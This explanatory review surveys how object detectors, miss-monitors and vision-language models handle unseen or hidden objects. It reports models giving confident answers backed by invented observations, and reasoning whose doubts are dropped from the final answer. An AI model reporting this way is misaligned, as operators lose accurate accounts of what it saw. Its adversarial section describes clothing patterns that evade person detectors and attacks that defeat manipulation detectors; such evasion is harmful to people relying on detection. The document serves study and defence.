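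| What happened to the unknown object | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as unknown | 24.8% | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| Reported as a known class | 16.0% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| No matching box | 59.2% | 80.3% | 95.0% |

Once the detector had drawn a box around an unknown object, the energy score marked it as unknown at similar rates in all three sets (61% in the near set, 50% in the far set and 60% in the farther set). Unknown recall fell from 24.8% in the near set to 3.0% in the farther set because the share of unknown objects that the detector drew boxes around fell from 41% to 5%.

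The same data show how misleading AUROC can be. On the other half of the farther set, which comes from Open Images, a score based on Faster R-CNN's intermediate features reached an AUROC of 0.977. That would be excellent for an image classifier, but the system marked only 3.4% of the labelled unknown objects as unknown.

### Why the strangest objects are the easiest to ignore

In image classification, images very unlike the training set are usually easier to flag. Every image gets an OOD score, and the scores of strange images tend to lie further from those of familiar ones. A detector first applies a confidence threshold, which removes objects that don't resemble a known class. A zebra might get a confidence of 0.7 for "horse" and pass a threshold of 0.5, and the OOD score may then be used to flag it. A washing machine might get no more than 0.1 for any class, so the detector discards its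 box, although an OOD score would probably have made it easy to flag.

Montoya and colleagues suggest that localisation itself may make similar objects easier to find, since a detector that has learned to outline horses can also outline zebras. The resemblance also leads to mislabelling. In the table above, Faster R-CNN reported 16% of the near objects as members of a known class, which could be worse than not reporting them if the operator acts on the label.

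The detectors for the farther set were trained on driving scenes, so part of the drop between near and farther could come from that training and not from the objects. The comparison between near and far avoids this problem because it uses the same detectors for both sets, and the share of objects without a box still rose from 59% to 80%.

One detector, RT-DETR, doesn't follow the pattern. With Mahalanobis distance as its score, its unknown recall on the COCO photographs was 22.8% in the near set, 6.6% in the far set and 25.0% in the farther set. Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR already trained on COCO, so many of the "unknown" objects in these photographs belonged to classes it had been trained to detect. Its recall is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle entirely new objects.

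All these figures depend on the confidence threshold, and Montoya and colleagues note that a lower threshold could uncover more unknown objects. The figures also depend on the labels, because when a system finds an unknown object that nobody labelled, the detection counts as a false positive and lowers precision. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the older measures alongside the new ones.

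### Detectors with an "unknown" class

A more direct approach is open-set object detection, in which the detector is meant to find any object, known or unknown, and then classify it as belonging to a known class or not. This requires a measure of objectness, the likelihood that a box tightly encloses a single object of any kind.

The usual training labels don't teach a detector to recognize unknown objects, because they mark these objects as background. Many methods therefore create additional labels, called pseudo-labels. OW-DETR (2022), for instance, looks for candidate boxes that match no label but cover parts of the image to which the network gives a high weight (its "attention"), and trains on these as "unknown". PROB (2023) instead models what the features of objects have in common across all classes.

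Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, compared four such detectors with their own, NAN-SPOT, which they published in May 2026. They argue that an ordinary detector already contains useful information about objectness, since it has trained on so many kinds of object. NAN-SPOT leaves the original detector as it is. For each candidate box it takes the feature vector $\mathbf{z}$ from the last hidden layer and computes

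$$\text{NAN}(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of active features}}$$

where a feature is active if its value is above zero. The vectors (0, 2, 0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both add up to 6. The first has two active features and a NAN of 3, while the second has four and a NAN of 1.5. Strong activity in a few features tends to indicate an object, although tiny fragments and boxes along the edge of the image also get high values.

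A small additional model combines this number with the highest known-class confidence and the size and position of the box. Boxes with high confidence keep their known class, boxes with low confidence but high objectness become "unknown", and the rest become background. This addresses the problem with the washing machine, because a low score for every known class is no longer enough to discard a box.

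To test the detectors, Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, COCO-Open, by relabelling an older one, COCO-Mixed. They removed ambiguous photographs and added missing labels by hand, and a second annotator checked the result. The number of labelled unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853, while the number of photographs stayed almost the same, at 890. The table gives unknown recall on both datasets and on LVIS, a collection with many rare categories.

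| Detector | COCO-Mixed | COCO-Open | LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR (2022) | 17.8% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| CAT (2023) | 15.9% | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| PROB (2023) | 46.9% | 37.6% | 17.7% |
| HYP-OW (2024) | 48.7% | 37.5% | 17.4% |
| NAN-SPOT (2026) | 48.1% | 39.2% | 18.1% |

Every detector scored 4 to 11 percentage points lower on COCO-Open than on COCO-Mixed, and a different detector did best on each. Both tests used the same detectors and probably most of the same photographs, so the most likely explanation is that the earlier labellers had marked the more conspicuous objects. If so, published recall figures for datasets with incomplete labels are too high.

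The results on LVIS are lower still. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to missing and inconsistent labels. Missing labels would explain extra false positives, but recall covers only labeled objects, so the objects in LVIS may be harder to find.

The 39.2% for NAN-SPOT can't be compared with the 14% in *FindMeIfYouCan*. Zhang and colleagues require more accurate boxes, averaging recall over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, but they consider the 100 highest-scoring candidates in each image. An average COCO-Open photograph has about two labelled unknown objects and between five and six known ones. Their comparison doesn't report precision for unknown objects, so it doesn't show how often an operator checking an "unknown" box would find only bare ground.

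NAN-SPOT also had the advantage of training on about 400 photographs in which people had labelled unknown objects, whereas the four earlier detectors trained on COCO's ordinary labels. Without the NAN value, its recall was still 37.4%, about the same as PROB's, so much of its performance seems to come from the labelled examples and the simpler cues. That helps developers, because the extra training took a few minutes, while the earlier methods needed 140 to 476 hours on more powerful hardware. But someone has to supply the examples, and everyday photographs may not teach a system much about shapes under a blanket seen from the air.

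The best of these detectors failed to report about 60% of the labelled unknown objects in COCO-Open. A report from one of them of no unknown objects in a yard is therefore weak evidence that the yard contains none.

### Monitors that look for misses

A monitor is a separate program that checks a detector while it runs and raises an alarm when the detector has probably missed something. The monitor can do this only if it has information that the detector lacks or failed to use.

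Part of that information may lie inside the detector. Miller and colleagues suggest looking for regions that Faster R-CNN's proposal step rated as likely objects but that have no box in the final output. In their tests, the proposal step had found every object that the classifier later rejected as background, but only because they put objects without a fitting proposal in a different category. They did not build a monitor based on this idea. Such a monitor would need a good way to choose among the 1,000 boxes that the proposal step passes on per image, nearly all of which are empty or redundant. It would also miss the objects that no proposal fitted, which made up a fifth of Faster R-CNN's misses.

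Ramanagopal and colleagues used other images of the same scene to find cars that a detector had missed. In video, tracking software uses the boxes from earlier frames to predict where each car should be in the current one. With a pair of cameras mounted side by side, their monitor shifts each box from the right-hand image to the matching place in the left-hand image. In either case, if the detector has no box at the expected place, the monitor flags a possible miss. The mismatch can have other causes, such as a tracking error or a false alarm in the other image, so a small classifier evaluates each candidate by its size, position and overlap with other boxes.

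They trained the whole system on scenes from a computer game and tested it on real traffic. With the most accurate of three detectors, the video monitor reached an average precision of 0.94, where 1 means ranking every real miss above every false candidate. Treating all candidates as misses already gave 0.87. The two methods complemented each other well, as the video comparison reported 1,335 misses and the camera comparison 1,509, with only 493 in both lists.

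The 0.94 measures how well the classifier sorts the candidates, so it excludes cars that produce no candidate. The effect on the detector as a whole was smaller. Adding the monitor's finds raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84.0% to 87.5% for the best detector and from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN.

This monitor can catch a missed object only if the detector finds that object at least once, in an earlier frame or through the other camera. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway and goes undetected for ten frames, by which time a collision may have happened. At ten frames per second, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in ten frames. If the detector never recognised the man under the foil blanket, the monitor would miss him too. A second camera beside the first would not help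 much, because it records almost the same view of the blanket.

Developers can also review such a monitor's alarms after a drive. Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the alarms from drives through Oxford and found that several junctions had roughly twice the error rate of others that looked similar. Such a map could show where a detector's usual detection probability is too high, but only for objects the detector sometimes finds.

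*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor that needs only one image. A second detector looks for eight kinds of body part, including heads, hands and feet. If it finds a hand that doesn't sufficiently overlap the box of any detected person, the monitor reports a missed person. The paper compares this monitor with a simpler check that replaced the body-part detector with another person detector, and with a version in which one network learned to detect both people and body parts.

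The table gives results for one of the three detector designs tested, on 11,691 COCO photographs. The number of photographs with a missed person is slightly different in the third row because joint training also changed the person detector.

| Monitor | Photographs with a missed person | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 3,885 | 373 | 55 |
| Separate body-part detector | 3,885 | 1,698 | 495 |
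| One network for people and parts | 3,834 | 1,982 | 355 |

The second person detector caught only 10% of the photographs in which the first had missed someone, probably because it had learned from the same kind of labels and so tended to overlook the same people. Using body parts raised this to 44%, and joint training raised it to 52%. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two designs and for a second set of photographs. Joint training also reduced the number of photographs in which the detector reported a person who wasn't there.

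Silence from the monitor can be treated like any other non-detection. In the third row of the table, the detector missed at least one person in 33% of all photographs, compared with 20% (1,852) of the 9,354 photographs that produced no alarm. The monitor's silence is therefore evidence that the detector missed nobody, but it does not rule out a miss.

A body-part monitor needs at least one part that is visible, large enough to recognise and clear of other people's boxes. If a detected adult stands behind a missed child, the child's head and hands may lie inside the adult's box, and the monitor will attribute them to the adult. The man under the blanket might set off an alarm if his feet stick out, but not if the blanket covers him completely. The monitor could not flag the woman at dusk, because her whole body covers only four pixels. Schwaiger and colleagues selected their test photographs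 using a minimum person size equivalent to a box of about 47 by 47 pixels.

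## Experiments on vision-language models

Object detectors and their monitors can only output boxes, scores and alarms. A vision-language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, takes in images or video with text and replies in text, so it can explain why it found nothing. If a user shows it the photograph of the house and asks how many people are in the kitchen, it should reply that the roof hides the kitchen. The roof is visible in the photograph, so the model has all the information it needs to give that reply. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often models give such replies.

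### Videos that hide the outcome

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 matched pairs of video questions built with a physics simulator, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In the unanswerable version of 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome, such as where a ball lands. In 500 pairs, the video stops before an unpredictable event has finished, such as a die tumbling. In the remaining 702, the video stays the same, but the question changes to one that cannot be answered from it, such as how much the colour red weighs.

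Let $a$ be the share of answerable versions that a model gets right, $r$ the share of unanswerable versions on which it abstains, and $f$ the share of answerable versions on which it abstains. The score is

$$a \times \max(0,\; r - f)$$

Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs. It gets 80 answerable versions right and abstains on 5, and it abstains on 45 unanswerable versions. Its score is $0.80 \times (0.45 - 0.05) = 0.32$. A model that gets every answerable version right but never abstains scores zero, and so does one that always abstains. Abstaining at random doesn't help, because it raises the abstention rate equally on answerable and unanswerable versions.

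The best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 when the prompt didn't mention abstention. Pramono and colleagues then added a hint, an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The best score rose to 0.568, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget, and most models answered about as accurately as before. The table shows how often six of the models abstained in the pairs with a wall.

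| Model | Outcome hidden, no hint | Outcome hidden, hint | Outcome visible, no hint | Outcome visible, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 75.7% | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 21.9% | 88.9% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 10.7% | 82.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.2% | 45.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7% | 58.4% | 4.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 21.8% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 20.0% |

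Without the hint, a model's decision to answer is very weak evidence that the video showed the outcome. If half of all videos hide the outcome, then among the videos that Gemini 3.1 Pro answers, the share with a hidden outcome is $0.781/(0.781+0.965)$, or 45%. With the hint, it falls to 11%. The hint also improved the results of Gemma, a small open model, but made it abstain on more than a third of the videos that showed the outcome.

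These figures come from a corrected version of the test. A review of the first version found that 226 pairs with a wall shared only 147 different answerable clips, and that some questions didn't match their videos. Pramono and colleagues discarded 24 pairs, corrected 22 and ran the models again. Without the hint, the 16 models abstained on 0.2% to 44.1% of hidden outcomes, compared with 0.3% to 23.7% in the first run. The paper still uses the older figures where it compares missing evidence with faulty questions.

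In that comparison, the typical model abstained about four times as often on faulty questions as on videos with missing evidence. A model can reject a faulty question, such as one about the weight of a colour, without looking at the video. The size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-5 Pro abstained on 23.8% of the faulty questions about unpredictable events but only 0.4% of the videos that stopped early, a ratio of more than 50. In the second run it abstained on 12.4% of those videos, which would reduce the ratio to about 2. Pramono and colleagues avoid mixing the two runs because the companies may have changed their models in between. The direction of the gap still seems reliable, because all 16 models abstained more on these faulty questions than on the videos that stopped early, even with the newer figures.

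Abstention also depended on the kind of hidden event. In the first run, models abstained 41% of the time when asked which of two balls racing through a tunnel came out first, but never when asked whether a block would slide off a surface. The hint raised the rate for the block question to only 4%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no questions (which include "Is anyone in the house?") discourage abstention because a guess seems to carry little risk.

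### Invented observations

When a vision-language model answers a question that can't be answered from the video, it usually supports the answer with details the video doesn't show. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 such answers from each of six models, and 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model, included at least one observation that wasn't in the video. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an object that entered from the right, hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back, but the video showed none of this. A language model did the labeling, and it agreed with two human annotators on about 93% of the labels they checked.

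This makes the text unreliable for an operator, since a timed account of a collision looks like evidence. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) documents the opposite of a miss: models report that a part is present after somebody has removed it. A model that fills in what is usually present will be unreliable at detecting that something is missing.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 44% of hidden outcomes with reasoning switched on and 14% with it off. The reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL model abstained on 10%, compared with 14% for the other version. In 17% to 24% of the reasoning models' unsupported answers, the written reasoning contained doubts that the final answer left out.

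### Signals that don't reach the answer

Pramono and colleagues looked for similar signals in a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. As the model processes a video and a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether the question was answerable.

A classifier trained and tested on the same kind of pair was perfect from the first layer, but this proves little, because a video with a wall looks different from one without. In the more useful test, where the classifier was trained on one kind of pair and tested on another, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The highest value came from training on videos with walls and testing on faulty questions. Both versions of a faulty-question pair use the same video, so recognising walls could not have helped. When Pramono and colleagues kept only the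 questions the model had answered wrongly, the figure was still 0.87.

These values are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each test after seeing its results. The signal was also weaker when transferred from walls to shortened videos, with an AUROC of 0.76. Still, the model contained some information about answerability when it gave an unsupported answer.

To find out whether this information affects the answer, Pramono and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions, scaled it to length one, and called it $v$. They then changed the hidden state $h$ in one layer while the model was writing:

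$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With the hint in the prompt and $\alpha = 10$, abstention on answerable questions rose from 11% to 54%. With $\alpha = -10$, abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 67% to 32%. The direction influences whether the model abstains, although the added abstentions on answerable questions are errors. Without the hint, adding $v$ had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. It had a large effect on LLaVA with or without the hint, so the ordinary prompt doesn't block the signal in every model.

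Pramono and colleagues conclude that the problem is in expression, not perception. The hint's large effect supports this for the bigger models, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. But the evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion, because $v$ could represent a general tendency to hedge, as they acknowledge.

### Asking whether a question has an answer

Real photographs give a similar result. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) collected 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. They removed questions whose wording showed whether they were answerable. In an earlier test, some questions were made unanswerable by blanking out table cells, and a classifier given only the images could identify these questions with more than 99% accuracy.

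When He and Chen gave models only a photograph and a question, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models on 16.3%. When they asked the models whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. But the closed models also rejected 32% of the answerable questions, up from 2%. An operator who first asks whether a photograph can show who is in the yard will catch many more unsupported answers but lose some good ones.

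*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in simulated rooms where furniture hides an object to a known degree. Every question in its test, SpatialUncertain, includes "Cannot determine" as an option. About 22% of the questions about hidden objects are unanswerable, so if a model abstained at random on these questions, about 22% of its abstentions would be correct.

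| Model | Abstentions that were right | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% |

The first column shows the precision of abstention and the second shows its recall. None of the eight models in the study exceeded 55% on both. The models were good at answering whether the object was visible, but they often went on to answer questions about its position or size when it wasn't visible.

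Zhang and colleagues also prompted the models to check the evidence and the viewpoint before answering. GPT-5-mini then abstained on 30.4% of the unanswerable questions instead of 8.4%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. With 22% of questions unanswerable, its overall accuracy drops from about 53% to 49%. The change is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does more harm than the loss of a correct one, which is the comparison behind Chow's rule.

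In another part of the study, the camera stood closer to one of two objects, which distorted their apparent relative sizes. In some pairs the objects were the same size, and in others the nearer one was smaller but looked larger. GPT-5.4 abstained on 17% of these misleading views and got the sizes right on another 16%. When asked to pick the most useful of five views, it chose correctly 71% of the time, so it could often identify a better view but rarely indicated that it needed one. Showing Gemini 2.5 Flash a second view raised its share of correct answers from 25% to 51%, while adding a depth map raised it only to 33%. An operator may therefore gain more by automatically supplying a second view than by waiting for the model to request one.

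### A test that never rewards abstention

Some tests can make abstention look worse than it is. Tripathi (2026) photographed 100 scenes twice for *VB*, a visibility benchmark, with one physical change between the two shots. One claim is that a laundry basket is visible. It is false for the first photograph, where the basket is outside the frame, and true for the second, where it is inside. The models could call each claim true or false, or abstain, and had to state their confidence.

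GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall scores, 0.728 and 0.727. GPT-5 was the most accurate on the questions it answered (85%, against 83% for GPT-4o), but it abstained on 78 of the 300 scored questions and scored 0.625. The correct answer to each of the 300 was either "true" or "false", so abstaining was never correct.

The main part of the score gives a correct answer its stated confidence, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.25. If a model has a probability $c$ of being right and states $c$ as its confidence, its expected score for answering is $c^2$. With two possible answers, the more likely one has $c \ge 0.5$, so answering has an expected score of at least 0.25 and abstaining never raises the expected score. Always stating a confidence of 1 would raise the expected score for answering to $c$, so this part of the score also rewards overconfidence.

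The benchmark can therefore measure whether a model recognises what is visible, but not whether it abstains when it should.

### Newer models and partial evidence

Newer generations have replaced many of the models in these tests, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and eight open models. Its benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 videos of everyday activities.

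It divides the questions into three levels instead of two. If a video clearly shows a kettle, the right response to a question about the kettle's colour is an answer. A video of a half-finished floor doesn't settle what the worker will do next but makes a good guess possible, so the right response is a guess worded as a guess. If the video contains nothing relevant, the right response is a refusal.

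With a plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 39.4%. The open models refused between 2.9% and 26.5%. The newest models did best but still answered more than half of the questions they should have refused. They also almost never worded an answer as a guess. In the middle group, GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer the clue supported on 85.5% of questions, but worded it as a guess on only 3.3%.

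Zhang and colleagues then offered all three kinds of response in the prompt. The table gives refusals under that prompt, with the unanswerable questions grouped by why the evidence was missing.

| Model | Hidden or out of frame | Too small or blurred | Before or after the clip | Questions with a useful clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 84.1% | 65.3% | 85.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% | 34.8% |
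| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.8% | 74.1% | 79.8% | 23.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.7% | 56.0% | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The first and third columns correspond to gaps in sensor coverage, and the second to a weak signal. The two newest models were better at refusing when the camera had missed the evidence than when the evidence was in view but unreadable. If the same is true of aerial photographs, these two models would be more likely to give an unsupported answer about the woman at dusk than about the people in the kitchen. InternVL showed the opposite pattern, so the result does not apply to all vision-language models.

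The last column shows the drawback of refusing, since a refusal there withholds a useful clue. For example, a car in the drive and a lit window don't prove that someone is at home, but a rescue team would want to know about them.

Zhang and colleagues also sent the models the questions without a video. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 5.2% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 15.8%, much less than when they had a video. Software around the model can easily check whether a video arrived, and this result suggests that it should do so rather than rely on the model.

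### Training models to abstain

A hint works only if somebody remembers to include it, so researchers have also tried to train abstention into the models. He and Chen's method makes the model write a decision first, either A for "answerable" or U for "unanswerable", followed by its reasons and its reply. Let $v_A$ and $v_U$ be the model's scores for the two letters. For an unanswerable question, one part of the training loss is

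$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (v_U - v_A)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the required lead. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the model scores A at 3 and U at 2, the loss is 3, and it reaches zero only when U leads by 2. For an answerable question, the two scores swap places. Another part of the loss makes the written reply follow from the chosen letter, because a model can otherwise write U and then answer anyway.

With this training, a small Qwen model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 86.3% of the test questions, up from 56.7%. Always answering would give about 50%. However, the training and test questions came from the same collection, and other language models had written and checked them. In a manual check of 100 questions, 93% had correct annotations. On a different test, the same model's F1 score for abstention was 53.3%, about one point above GPT-4o. That is good for a model of its size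 but much weaker than the first result might suggest.

Training can also make a model too cautious. SpatialUncertain trained another Qwen model on its simulated rooms, and abstention on unanswerable questions about hidden objects rose from 69% to 95%, while accuracy on answerable ones rose from 53% to 75%. On the misleading views of two objects, the model stopped choosing the one that merely looked larger, but it gave the correct size on only 14% of those views and abstained on the other 86%.

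In the ClueProbe experiments, whether a model refused or guessed depended heavily on its training examples. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same videos and questions, changing only the target reply for questions with a useful clue. The copy trained to refuse these questions refused 92% of such questions in the test, as well as 16% of the fully answerable ones. The copy trained to guess gave an appropriate guess on 40% of the questions with a useful clue, up from 1.6% before training, and refused only 2% of the fully answerable ones.

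Both copies had been trained with the three options in the prompt. With the plain prompt, the guessing copy refused 47% of the unanswerable questions. A third copy, trained with both prompts, refused 89% of them without any hint, compared with 11% for the original model. The third copy answered 86% of the answerable questions correctly, down from 89%.

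## Tests against an adversary

Nobody in the tests described so far was trying to avoid detection. The miss rates are averages over the situations in the test photographs, so they don't limit how often a detector will miss an opponent who can choose the situation. If a detector misses 2% of the people in ordinary photographs, someone who works out what those people have in common can arrange to be missed nearly every time.

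Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They found one misread example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, with a single pixel slightly changed. The copies made up half of a new test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to refuse uncertain inputs, had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary letters. On the new test its error rate was 76.8%, although it refused 24% of the letters, hardly more than the 21% it had refused before. (The 76.8% probably covers only the copies, since the other half of the test was ordinary letters.)

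### Altering and hiding

An opponent who alters the input makes the model misread a signal it receives. For example, a man might cross a yard in a shirt whose printed pattern makes a detector classify him as background. This attack usually requires some knowledge of the detector or a similar one. The man is still visible in the photograph, so a person looking at it would notice him at once, and better software might too.

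An opponent can hide by stepping under the roof, which requires no knowledge of the model and works against every model. The scene still looks familiar, so an unfamiliarity score won't flag it. In the earlier calculation with yards and roofs, altering lowers the detection probability in the yard, while hiding moves people from the yard to the house.

Camouflage made for human eyes doesn't necessarily work on software. In the physical tests in *AdvTiles* (2026), pedestrians in ordinary camouflage clothing were almost as easy to detect as anyone else. Clothing with a pattern designed to defeat person detectors evaded detection in more than 90% of cases at most viewing angles. The difference might be smaller in a forest, where ordinary camouflage matches its surroundings.

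### Clothing that person detectors miss

*AdvTiles* tested patterns from every angle around the wearer, which matters because an obvious countermeasure is to look again from another side. An earlier pattern in the same test worked well from some angles and badly from others, so a second camera would often have detected its wearer. The newer pattern works badly from fewer angles.

Thermal cameras are vulnerable too. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports a test in which the same volunteers stood in the same positions in three kinds of clothing. The table gives the evasion rate against YOLOv9, a widely used detector.

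| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Random thermal pattern | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Pattern designed against the detector | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The random pattern roughly tripled the evasion rate without using any knowledge of the detector, so part of the designed pattern's effect comes from looking unusual and the rest comes from its design.

Suppose that 30% of yards have one person in view and the software raises a false alarm at 5% of the empty ones. Applying Bayes' rule to the outdoor figures, an empty result lowers the chance that someone is there from 30% to 3.6% if people wear ordinary clothes, but only to 25.7% if they wear the designed pattern. A system that still used the detection probability for ordinary clothes would report 3.6% in both cases.

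Defences built into the detector may not restore the original figure. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes shirts and trousers that defeated several such defences at once. The physical evidence is thin, because it comes from two actors aged 22 to 28, both at least 178 cm tall, who turned in circles in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful if no "person" box had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the actor. A loosely fitting box therefore counted as a miss, even though it might well have alerted an operator to the person.

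### Several sensors and one cover

Adding a second type of sensor helps when an attack that defeats the first does not work on the second. For example, a colour pattern that confuses an ordinary camera may not appear in a thermal image. But an opponent who knows about both sensors can design an attack against both. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five volunteers appeared in groups of two to four before detectors that combine visible and thermal images. One set of clothing evaded several detectors that merge the images in different ways, across various scenes, angles and distances. The researchers compared it with ordinary clothing, random patterns and an earlier attack, but left out two other attacks because they could not get the special materials.

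Detectors that use less common sensors can also be fooled. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) reports that clothing with a black-and-white pattern let pedestrians evade a detector that uses such a camera, both in simulation and outdoors.

If two sensors each miss 10% of people and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If a share $s$ of the people have cover that hides them from both sensors, the miss rate becomes $s + 0.01(1-s)$, or 20.8% when $s$ is 0.2. In an ordinary search, $s$ depends on the weather and the time of day, and past searches can help estimate it, but an opponent can raise it to 1 by giving everyone such cover.

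Extra sensors still make evasion harder, because one garment has to work against all of them. They help less when people are under a roof, which blocks a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one. A sensor in a different place may help more, like the street-level camera that found people indoors in the earlier example.

### Ten detectors of manipulated images

Another response is to add a detector, a program that checks each image for signs of manipulation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Their attacks changed the pixels of ordinary images just enough to make a classifier choose a wrong label. They tested each detector against an attacker who was unaware of it, one who knew what type it was, and one who knew everything about it.

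Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Against a fully informed attacker, five made the attack no harder and three made it slightly harder. The other two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One detector caught 98.5% of manipulated digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger. Another detector compared an image's features with those of the training images, much as some out-of-distribution scores do. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of the manipulated images as more familiar than the originals.

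The most effective detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed. It still caught 60% of the manipulated images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, but a better attack then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the better attack needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. The detector would have seemed fairly secure if the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, so a defence that survives one attack may only have been tested against a weak one.

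Attackers didn't need access to the original detector. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the randomised network on separate data and designed images to fool the copy. Of the digit images, 90% also fooled the original.

### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that refusing a manipulated image is not much easier than working out what it originally showed. His theorem limits the attacker to changes of at most $\epsilon$. For example, $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows each colour value to move by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range.

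Suppose a detector labels a photograph $x$ correctly, and for every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that correctly labels $x$ and every altered version within $\epsilon/2$, without refusing any. Given an altered photograph $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image.

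The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The label is always correct, because

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$$

and the detector never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Error-correcting codes rely on the same argument, which is why a code that can detect four errors in a message can correct two.

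The search would take far too long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He therefore uses the theorem to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and most of the 14 had never been tested against an attacker who adapted to them.

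The theorem also works in reverse, so a detector should withstand changes about twice as large as a classifier can. Results for certified defences, whose accuracy is mathematically proven, fit this well. A classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at $\epsilon = 4/255$, and a detector had 37% at $8/255$.

Tramèr's proof doesn't cover attacks that alter a patch of an image, because the size of a patch is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't obey the inequality above. The same is probably true of patterns printed on clothing. The proof also assumes a familiar image with a correct label, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar object that an opponent disguises as a familiar one.

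### Attacks on unfamiliarity scores

An attacker can disguise an unfamiliar image as familiar so the system accepts it, or make a familiar image look strange so the system refuses it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reported that leading out-of-distribution detectors could fail catastrophically under both attacks, and proposed a defence called ALOE, which trains the network on altered familiar images and altered outliers.

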